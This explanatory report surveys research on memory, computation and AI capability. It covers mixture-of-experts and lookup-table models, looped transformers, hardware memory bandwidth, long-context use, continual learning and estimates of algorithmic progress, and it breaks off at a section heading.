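In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The other experts take up memory but add no computation for that token.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek compared this design with a dense model in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). They also tested a lookup table called Engram. All their models used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The scores are percentages.

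| Test | Dense (4.1 billion parameters) | Experts (26.7 billion) | Experts and table (26.7 billion) | Experts and larger table (39.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Less familiar facts (PopQA) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
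| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Adding experts while keeping the computation per token fixed raised the score on school maths by 23 points and on trivia by 16. Extra parameters therefore help even when they add no computation. But an expert can store a procedure as easily as a fact, so this result doesn't show that storing more facts improves reasoning.

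Engram comes closer to pure storage. After each token, the program uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens into row numbers in a very large table. It fetches the numbers stored in those rows and compares them with the network's current state, adding them to that state if they fit the context and mostly suppressing them if they don't. This takes the same amount of computation however large the table is.

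The table is meant to save computation on familiar phrases. An ordinary model needs about six layers to identify who "Diana, Princess of Wales" is. Its internal state corresponds to the country Wales after the first two layers, then to a royal title, and later to Diana.

Cheng and colleagues trained models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, about a tenth of which were active on each token. To find the best use of the inactive parameters, they divided them between experts and the table of stored phrases in different proportions. At both sizes, the loss was lowest with 20 to 25 per cent of them in the table. In the larger model, the loss fell from 1.725 with no table to 1.711, which corresponds to a relative increase of about 1.4 per cent in the average probability of the correct token. A model with about 60 per cent in the table did no better than one without it, and larger shares did worse.

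The 26.7-billion-parameter model with a table had 55 experts in each layer instead of 72, which freed 5.7 billion parameters. Although the table was designed for recall, the model scored 5 points higher with it on varied reasoning problems and only 1.9 points higher on trivia. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer had to reconstruct common phrases, which left more layers for everything else. In support, they found that the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it. If they are right, better-organised storage gave the network the equivalent of extra computing steps.

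When they also switched the table off in the finished model, the model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on factual tests, but 81 to 93 per cent on questions about a passage it was given. This suggests that most of the facts were in the table, although the network had learned to rely on the table and might have stored more facts elsewhere if trained without it.

These gains came without more parameters or more computation per token, so they support the version of the memory account that stresses how the store is organised. Capacity helped too. When the researchers enlarged only the table on a smaller model, the loss kept falling steadily up to about 13 billion extra parameters. The table doesn't need fast memory, because the tokens determine which rows the program will need and it can fetch them early. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory, outside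 the AI chip, slowed the models by less than 3 per cent.

### Fixed depth and written-out reasoning

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 30 in Cheng and colleagues' models. Much of the work within a layer happens in parallel, but each layer needs the previous layer's output. The number of successive steps per token is therefore the same for easy and hard questions. This limit resembles Feldman and Ballard's estimate of about a hundred steps for recognising a face.

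In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more precise version of this limit. If a widely held conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles in a single pass.

A model can get around this by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a 30-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can perform up to 30,000 layers of work in sequence. The extra tokens also increase *inference compute*, the computation a model uses each time it answers.

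Extra inference compute can partly replace a larger model, much as extra search replaced training in Jones's Hex programs. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a small language model could beat one 14 times larger with the same total compute, on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, using the compute for training worked better.

Written reasoning adds working storage as well as steps, because the model can keep intermediate results in the text. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes newer methods that do the intermediate work in the network's internal numbers instead of in words. One of them, the *looped* transformer, runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. This adds steps without adding parameters, so it tests the effect of extra steps better than written reasoning does.

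### Looped models

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped models with ordinary models that had either the same number of parameters or the same number of steps. In one task, a network had to add 32 three-digit numbers without outputting intermediate steps. A network with one layer got no sums right, and one with 12 layers got them all right. A single layer looped 12 times got 99.6 per cent right with a twelfth of the 12-layer network's parameters.

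They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The scores are again percentages.

| Model | Facts from memory | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 4.0 | 19.3 | 17.7 | 24.1 |
| 6 layers, looped 4 times | 8.2 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| 24 layers | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

The looped model did as well as the 24-layer model on maths problems, despite having a quarter as many layers. It did better than the 24-layer model on simple reasoning, such as following a chain of assignments like a = 1, c = a. Looping also improved recall, but closed only 58 per cent of the gap with the 24-layer model.

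*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced a family of looped models called Ouro, tested storage and reasoning separately. In the storage test, small networks memorised invented biographies that gave people's birth dates, universities and employers. They held about 2 bits per parameter whether or not they were looped, so looping added no capacity. In the reasoning test, networks had to evaluate long arithmetic expressions in a single pass. On the hardest ones, a three-layer network scored 11 per cent and a twelve-layer network scored 35 per cent. A three-layer network looped four times, which performed as much computation as the twelve-layer one, scored 92 per cent. One possible reason is that the looped network could learn each operation once, while a conventional network may have to learn it again at every depth.

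The larger Ouro models were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. One with 1.4 billion parameters and four loops scored 82 per cent on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 60 per cent for Alibaba's conventional 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, the Ouro model scored 67 per cent and Qwen3 scored 73. The comparison is rough because the models were trained on different data. The looped model needed less memory, but its four passes through 1.4 billion parameters took more computation than one pass through 4 billion.

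The same model's MMLU score rose from 41 per cent with one loop to 60 with two and 67 with four, the number used for most of its training, then fell to 64 with eight. Running these networks longer, as in McCarthy's slow-run test, therefore helped only up to about the number of loops they had trained with.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the benefit of repeating layers by training 116 models that each applied 20 layers per token. Some had 20 different layers, while others were looped, repeating a smaller group two, four or eight times. In the scaling law, repeating a group r times was equivalent to multiplying its parameters by r^0.46, so four repeats were equivalent to 1.9 different groups. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as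 an ordinary one with a billion.

For general text prediction, then, new layers are normally a better choice than repeated ones if the developer has enough memory. How much repetition helps depends on the design, though. Adding parallel channels that carry information between loops raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.65, which makes four repeats equivalent to about 2.5 groups.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

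The most striking claim in favour of computing steps over network size comes from work on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with two layers and 7 million parameters. The model keeps a current answer and a block of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

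The model solved 44.6 per cent of the first ARC-AGI set and 7.8 per cent of the harder second one. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8 and 1.3 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0 and 4.9 per cent. xAI's Grok 4 did better than the small model, scoring 66.7 and 16.0 per cent. These scores date from September 2025, and large models have improved a good deal since. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the work won first place among the competition's papers.

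More storage made the network less accurate on difficult sudokus. With only 1,000 puzzles to learn from, a four-layer version scored 79.5 per cent, while a two-layer version that was applied more often scored 87.4 per cent. Adding expert subnetworks also made the results worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorised the few examples they had, but says there is no theory to back this up.

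*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated steps added little to the score of a published version of the model. It reached 38.25 per cent after the first cycle of updates and about 40 per cent after all of them. Voting made a bigger difference. The program solves 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and picks the most common answer. With a single version, the score fell from about 40 to 29.25 per cent.

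The model also depends on a code that identifies each puzzle, which it learns from the puzzle's examples during training. When Roye-Azar and colleagues supplied the wrong code, the score fell to zero. They suggest that the code works like a key that retrieves a small program for that puzzle. The count of 7 million parameters excludes these codes. Each code has 512 numbers, so separate codes for 1,000 versions of each of the 400 test puzzles would add about 200 million numbers.

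The Tiny Recursive Model is therefore weak evidence that more computing steps can replace storage. Repetition may still have mattered during training, which rewarded the network for improving its answer over many rounds. But the finished system also relies on stored codes and a lot of voting, and it can't attempt a new puzzle without first training on that puzzle's examples.

### Which results hold for large models

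Tests on models of widely different sizes support the finding about facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, such as the year a minor institution opened. Across 93 models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active on each token, as expected if recall depends on storage.

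Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. But on general benchmarks, researchers have estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months. Better methods have evidently made reasoning more compact, but not the storage of obscure facts. A model can't work out a minor institution's founding year by reasoning for longer, so it has to store the year or look it up. Li's selection of questions somewhat exaggerates the link with size, because he dropped any that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered. That seems unlikely to explain the lack of improvement over time.

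Reasoning can also improve without more storage or computing steps. Saunshi and colleagues retrained their 24-layer model with a small penalty that pushed successive groups of layers to resemble one another, as they would in a looped model. Its score on maths word problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4 per cent, although it predicted text no better than before. Only the training procedure changed, so this gain counts as algorithmic.

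There is less evidence on looping at large sizes. Schwethelm and colleagues trained one more pair of models with 20 times their earlier maximum compute, and the looped model trailed by about as much as before. But that compute was still only about a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Ouro was trained on roughly the same scale as GPT-3, but there was no conventional model trained on the same data for comparison. The best split for Engram was the same at two sizes, but those sizes differed by less than a factor of two. OpenAI's advice in 2020 also rested on regular trends across many smaller runs, and Gopher was still four times too large.

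## Memory limits in today's deployed models

Language models have two memory limits. Chips can't fetch data from memory fast enough to keep their arithmetic circuits busy, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Models also normally retain nothing from one job to the next. Faster memory chips would ease the first limit but not the second.

### Reading the weights for every token

A language model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A dense model's parameters, also called *weights*, do not fit in the small, fast memory beside the chip's arithmetic circuits, so the chip must fetch them all from its main memory for every token.

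Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs 4.8 milliseconds to fetch them for each token. Each token also takes about 16 billion arithmetic operations, which the chip can do in 0.016 milliseconds at 990 trillion operations a second. The arithmetic circuits therefore sit idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and the model can write at most about 210 tokens a second. Doubling the memory speed would make it write almost twice as fast, but it would write no faster with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory.

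Reading a prompt takes less memory traffic per operation than writing a reply, because the chip has the whole text from the start and can process many tokens each time it fetches the weights. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 model moves about 100 times as many bytes per operation when it writes as when it reads. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared two models of similar size on an Intel processor. GPT-2, which writes token by token, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, although both performed about the same number of operations.

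### Serving many users at once

When a company serves many users at once, the chip can read the weights once, produce the next token for every user, and repeat. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 1.6 milliseconds, which is still less than the time needed to read the weights. Total output therefore rises a hundredfold, to about 21,000 tokens a second, and nobody waits longer. On these figures, arithmetic would become the limit only at about 300 users.

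In practice the chip usually runs out of memory before arithmetic becomes the limit. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a *key-value cache*. In Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, the cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about a gigabyte. Once the weights are loaded, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for about 60 such conversations. To generate one new token for each of them, the chip must read the weights and all the caches. This takes about 24 milliseconds, compared with little more than one for the arithmetic, so each user gets about 42 tokens a second.

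Tests of real systems show a similar pattern. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* gives a speed of 216 tokens a second for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B300 chips handling one request. On the related B200, with 64 requests at once, each user got 40 tokens a second, but total output was about 12 times higher.

Providers can therefore choose between fast tokens and cheap ones. Erdil (2025) worked out this trade-off for several popular models in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. In February 2026, Anthropic began selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generated text up to 2.5 times faster for six times the price. The company said the model's abilities were the same.

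Better algorithms can reduce the amount of data that has to move. Gholami and colleagues note that developers can store weights in four bits each with little loss of accuracy. The 16-gigabyte model would then take up 4 gigabytes and could be read in 1.2 milliseconds, the same time the full model would take with memory four times as fast. DeepSeek redesigned the key-value cache of its V3 model so that each token takes about 70 kilobytes, compared with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B, although V3 has more parameters.

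In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, the way it processes a prompt. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google showed in 2022 that this could make a model two to three times faster without changing the distribution of its answers.

### Arithmetic has grown faster than memory

Gholami and colleagues found that the peak arithmetic speed of server chips tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data, grew by a factor of 1.6. Over 20 years, arithmetic speed increased 60,000-fold and bandwidth 100-fold. William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted this problem in 1995 and called it the "memory wall".

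Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the speed of Nvidia's chips at high-precision arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, speed at low-precision arithmetic rose at least 56-fold between the A100 of 2020 and the Rubin chip of 2026, while bandwidth rose 11-fold. Such comparisons can exaggerate the bandwidth problem when the newer chip uses shorter numbers, because shorter numbers also leave fewer bytes to move.

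The industry has started to respond to these limits. *AI chips*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, so memory and communication seem to have improved faster than arithmetic.

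In AI chips, memory now costs far more than the processors that do the arithmetic. In *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, Somala (2026) estimates that high-bandwidth memory (memory chips stacked close to the processor) rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while processors stayed near 13 per cent. Epoch AI also found that AI chips used over 90 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory made in 2025.

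Memory supply has not kept up with demand. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, was 369 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Shipments had grown only about 4 per cent, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix, the second-largest manufacturer, says the shortage could last through 2030.

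AI agents have increased the demand for memory. An agent works in many small steps, such as reading a file or running a test, and each step builds on everything that came before. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic on commercial systems. In the paper's recorded coding sessions, more than 95 per cent of the input was text the model had already processed. A provider that keeps the cache can avoid processing that text again, which saves compute but uses more memory.

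This shortage raises the price of AI and limits how many people can use the largest models. It doesn't make a given model less capable at a given task, except where a developer chooses a smaller model or a shorter context to save money.

### Do faster chips give better answers?

Some companies have tried to avoid the memory wall by putting all the memory on the processor. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that holds 44 gigabytes and can read them at 21,000 terabytes a second, fast enough to fetch the 16-gigabyte model in under a millionth of a second. In 2024 Cerebras reported 1,800 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B, about nine times the H100's theoretical maximum for one user. At that speed each token still takes more than half a millisecond, so delays other than reading memory clearly limited the speed.

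This approach has a limit too, because memory on the processor takes up a lot of space. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the chips of Cerebras and its competitor Groq, and that both companies had to add external memory. The first model OpenAI offered for coding on Cerebras hardware, in February 2026, was a smaller and less capable version of its main coding model.

As in McCarthy's slow-run test, a faster chip changes only the waiting time, apart from small rounding differences and any randomness in how the model picks tokens. But when a user has a deadline, a faster chip lets a reasoning model write more tokens before replying, which can improve the answer only if the model can use them well. In ten seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model could write about 2,100 tokens on an H100 and 18,000 on the Cerebras chip.

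Faster writing also speeds up research, because reasoning models have to write out many attempts at each problem during training, and developers reinforce the successful ones. Moravec's modest argument applies here to memory bandwidth as it did to arithmetic speed.

### How well models use a long context

Developers normally stop changing a model's weights when they release it. After that, anything the model learns while working has to stay in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, or in notes it can read later. A model with no notes from earlier sessions can't recall them, much like H.M. after his operation.

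Context windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to a million or more in several recent models, but a model may not use all of its window well. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked about it in different words. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character has been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of the questions correctly when the texts were very short, but 69.7 per cent when they were 32,000 tokens long. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half what they had on short texts, although their developers advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens.

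Models can also fail on long inputs after finding the right passage. Later that year, Yufeng Du and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and general questions with varying amounts of irrelevant text. Performance fell by 14 to 85 per cent as the input got longer, even when the models could repeat the relevant information perfectly. It also fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, which contains nothing to distract a model.

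In both experiments the text fitted easily into the window, so lack of room can't explain the errors. The models had learned procedures that worked less well on long inputs. Better training seems to help, since newer models do much better with windows of the same size. In one test, the model is given a million-token conversation containing eight near-identical requests and has to reproduce its reply to a particular one. Anthropic reported a score of 18.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, so size may account for some of the improvement.

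### Patel's case for continual learning

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that the main obstacle to useful AI workers was their lack of *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving from experience. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. A person who began at that level would improve with feedback, but the models didn't, so he still hired people.

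Patel thought that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements. He compared giving instructions to a model with teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each make one attempt and leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes notes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument, and no student learns to play, however good the notes become.

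He granted that models learn within a session. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, a model's suggestions became good, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. To get round this, coding agents summarised a long session and continued from the summary. In his experience, Anthropic's Claude Code then often undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

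Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that models' learning differed from human learning in degree. People at work notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning does something similar. Current models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. Greenblatt expected both to improve gradually. He also thought that, on most useful tasks at the time, models weren't held back by a lack of learning on the job. In programming, for instance, they still couldn't match a person given three hours, mainly because they got confused or managed the work badly.

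The disagreement is partly about which jobs matter. Editing for a particular podcast depends on one person's taste, which no training set contains. A programming task often comes with a clear description and tests that show whether the solution works, so a capable newcomer can do it.

### Retrieval, notes and changes to the weights

A simple way to give a model new information is *retrieval*, which lets it search for documents and add them to its context. This works well for facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported in March 2025 that GPT-4o scored 38 per cent on its own, while a version that could search the web scored 90 per cent. But retrieval only gives a model text to read, and the students in Patel's saxophone example could not learn to play from written instructions.

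Agents can also write their own notes. In September 2025 Anthropic gave its agents a folder where they could keep files between sessions, and a tool that removed old material from the context. Together these improved performance on an internal test of long searches by 39 per cent. Removing old material alone improved it by 29 per cent.

An agent's performance depends heavily on how it organises its notes. In October 2025 Qizheng Zhang and colleagues described an agent that kept rewriting a single set of notes while working through a series of tasks. By the sixtieth task the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. It then condensed them to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had achieved without notes. Patel complained about the same kind of loss. When Zhang and colleagues had the agent add and revise separate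 entries instead, it did about 10 per cent better than strong alternative methods on a test of everyday software tasks.

Changing the weights would be closest to what people do, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured it in 2025 by teaching models new facts and then testing them on older questions. When they adjusted all the parameters, the score on the older questions fell by 89 per cent. When they trained a small set of additional parameters instead, it fell by 71 per cent. A third model had a built-in lookup memory, a relative of the Engram table, and they changed only the entries most specific to the new facts. It learned as much as the others, and its score on the older questions fell by 11 per cent.

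The choice of training material also matters. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model on passages and then asked it questions about them with the passages removed. The model answered 33.5 per cent correctly after training on the text alone, and 47 per cent when it first wrote out implications of each passage, in a style it had learned by trial and error, and trained on those too. It still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported more success with skills. Their model saw an example of a task, used it to produce its own answer, and then trained itself to answer the same way without the example. It learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

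At least one company already updates a model continually. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, began using people's reactions to suggested edits to retrain the model that makes them. It could release a new version and collect fresh data within about two hours. The retrained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often. However, the model learned what programmers in general wanted, and everyone got the same version.

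Separate weights for each user would bring back the problem of moving data. A hundred users of the 8-billion-parameter model can share one 16-gigabyte copy, but a hundred personal copies would take up 1.6 terabytes, and reading them all would take nearly half a second per round of tokens instead of 4.8 milliseconds. Sharing one copy and storing a small adjustment for each user avoids most of this. If each adjustment were 1 per cent of the model's size, a hundred of them would only double the data to read.

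### Long tasks without lasting learning

Since Patel wrote his essay, agents with fixed weights have become able to complete much longer tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the testing organisation METR could measure. These figures are how long a skilled person would take, not how long the model worked, and the model completes such tasks only about half the time.

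Anthropic also describes an AI safety project in which agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. The aim was to train a strong model on a weaker model's judgements and get as close as possible to the results of training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

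The agents didn't need lasting changes to their weights for this, because they could keep their results in files and messages. This works particularly well for software projects, because the code records what an agent has done so far and the tests show what still needs fixing. A long project also often consists of many short ones. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of error in Anthropic's systems, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Much of that time would have gone into understanding other people's code.

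These results count strongly against the idea that models need continual learning to do long or difficult work. They are less relevant to Patel's podcast editor, because a skilled person can start METR's tasks without knowing the project. METR found in 2025 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to fix the same problems in its software. The contractors were competent programmers, so most of the difference probably came from familiarity with the code. A model that matches a contractor on a 12-hour task may therefore save an experienced employee only an hour or two.

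Developers have trained many work skills into models before release. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to the companies that build practice environments for web browsers and spreadsheets, and argued that people don't need to rehearse every program they might ever use. Such training can replace much on-the-job learning where many customers need the same skill, but it can't cover what only one employer knows.

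### Too little storage or no good way to learn

Models seem to have enough capacity to store what they would learn on a job. Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in 10 bits a second, so someone who works 40 hours a week for six months would take in about 37 million bits. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Six months of experience would use little more than a thousandth of that, and would still fit if the estimate for people were a hundred times too low. A trained model's parameters are already in use, but Lin and colleagues' results suggest that how much it forgets depends heavily on which parameters new training changes.

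The context window is a much less efficient place to store experience. A million tokens of English take up about 4 megabytes as text. At Llama 3.1 8B's rate, the cache for them would take up 131 gigabytes, more than an H100 can hold, and the chips would have to reread it for every token the model generated. More and faster memory or smaller caches would make longer histories practical. That might be enough for many jobs if models also get better at using long contexts.

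The remaining gap is therefore mainly algorithmic. Models lack a reliable way to decide what is worth keeping, learn it from a few examples and store it without damaging what they already know. The two weaknesses Greenblatt describes, poor self-checking and slow learning from each example, are both faults in the learning procedure. The evidence is still indirect, because the weight-update experiments used fairly small models and covered a limited series of facts or skills. A direct test would give the same model a much larger memory store in one trial and a better learning rule in another, then compare how much it improved over six months in a real job.

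## How much of AI's progress came from better algorithms

Nobody has yet run that trial. But researchers have trained old and new kinds of network side by side, and compared hundreds of past models, to work out how much AI has gained from better algorithms so far. They usually express the gain as an amount of compute saved.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Hippke's factor of 32 between the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish is an example, although it refers to compute used in play. For language models, researchers usually measure performance by pretraining loss and count only training compute.

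The gain from a better algorithm may differ between small and large training runs, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function, f(C). If the old method needs C operations to reach a given loss, the new one needs C/f(C).

Suppose the old method reaches a certain loss with 10^20 operations and the new one reaches it with 10^19. Then f(10^20) is 10. The gain in larger runs depends on how quickly each method improves with compute. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^−0.07 with the old method and C^−0.1 with the new one. With 100 times the compute, the old method reduces this part to 72 per cent of its value. The new method needs only 25 times the compute for the same reduction, or 2.5 × 10^20 operations. So f(10^22) is 10^22 divided by 2.5 × 10^20, or 40.

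In this example the gain grows as C^0.3, because 1 − 0.07/0.1 = 0.3. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be 10 at every size. An improvement whose gain grows with compute is *scale-dependent*. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. Some scale-dependent improvements make small models worse.

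Compute-equivalent gain does not account for how long operations take. FlashAttention, a widely used technique that reduces how often a chip fetches data from memory, speeds up training without changing the number of operations. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore 1, which means no gain.

### Estimates from past models

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown calculated how much compute later image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet. Between 2012 and 2019 the amount fell 44-fold, from about 5 × 10^17 operations to about 10^16, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have become about 11 times faster over the same period.

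Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate for language models in 2024. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* explains that they fitted the losses of 231 models with a version of the scaling law in which parameters and training data become more effective each year. They took the yearly improvement that best fitted the data as their estimate of algorithmic progress. The estimated improvement was about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or between two and a half and three times a year.

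Over roughly the same period, the compute used in training grew about ten-million-fold. Because the two gains multiply, researchers compare them by their logarithms. The 22,000-fold gain from algorithms is 4.3 powers of ten and the gain from compute is 7, so algorithms contributed a little under two-fifths of the total.

With this method, it is hard to separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its size, since later models were usually larger. In 2025 Whitfill argued that correcting for this might reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten.

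*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates close to Ho's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated threefold a year from the falling price of running a model that achieves a given benchmark score. They used only open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling cost of hardware.

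The agreement offers limited reassurance because the price of running a model reflects inference compute, while Ho measured training compute. A developer can lower either by raising the other, for instance by training a small model for longer to reduce inference compute.

Estimates based on test scores tend to be higher than those based on loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (December 2025), put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability and found that algorithmic efficiency had improved about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It also calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer, because these figures include gains from better training data.

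*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year. For each of several levels on an index of ability, its author took the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute over time. On a weighted average of these lines, the compute needed fell by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58-fold.

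If the first models to reach a level used compute very inefficiently, the line starts too high and falls too steeply. That doesn't seem to explain the whole result, because the compute needed still fell 16- to 26-fold a year at three levels that included none of the models suspected of inefficiency.

A bigger problem is that newer models have often been trained more on questions like those in the tests, or on the actual questions. They have also had more training in reasoning, which raises scores without making pretraining more efficient. The estimate also covers only catching up with an existing model, which a company can do by training on that model's answers. The first company to reach a new level has no such answers to train on.

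### Removing improvements one at a time

These estimates attribute to algorithms whatever improvement the date explains, without identifying which algorithms were responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify them by training a small modern transformer, replacing one component at a time with an older alternative, and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Researchers call this an *ablation* experiment.

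Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. The schedule that sets how fast the network learns made almost no difference, and newer ways of representing word order helped a little. The larger gains came from steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a suitable range and from the rule for updating the parameters.

Improvements also saved less compute together than their separate effects implied. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Presumably some improvements solve the same problem, so a network that already has one benefits less from another.

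They couldn't easily test everything, so they took further estimates from other research: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. Ho's figure of 22,000 is about 290 times as large.

### The change from LSTMs to transformers

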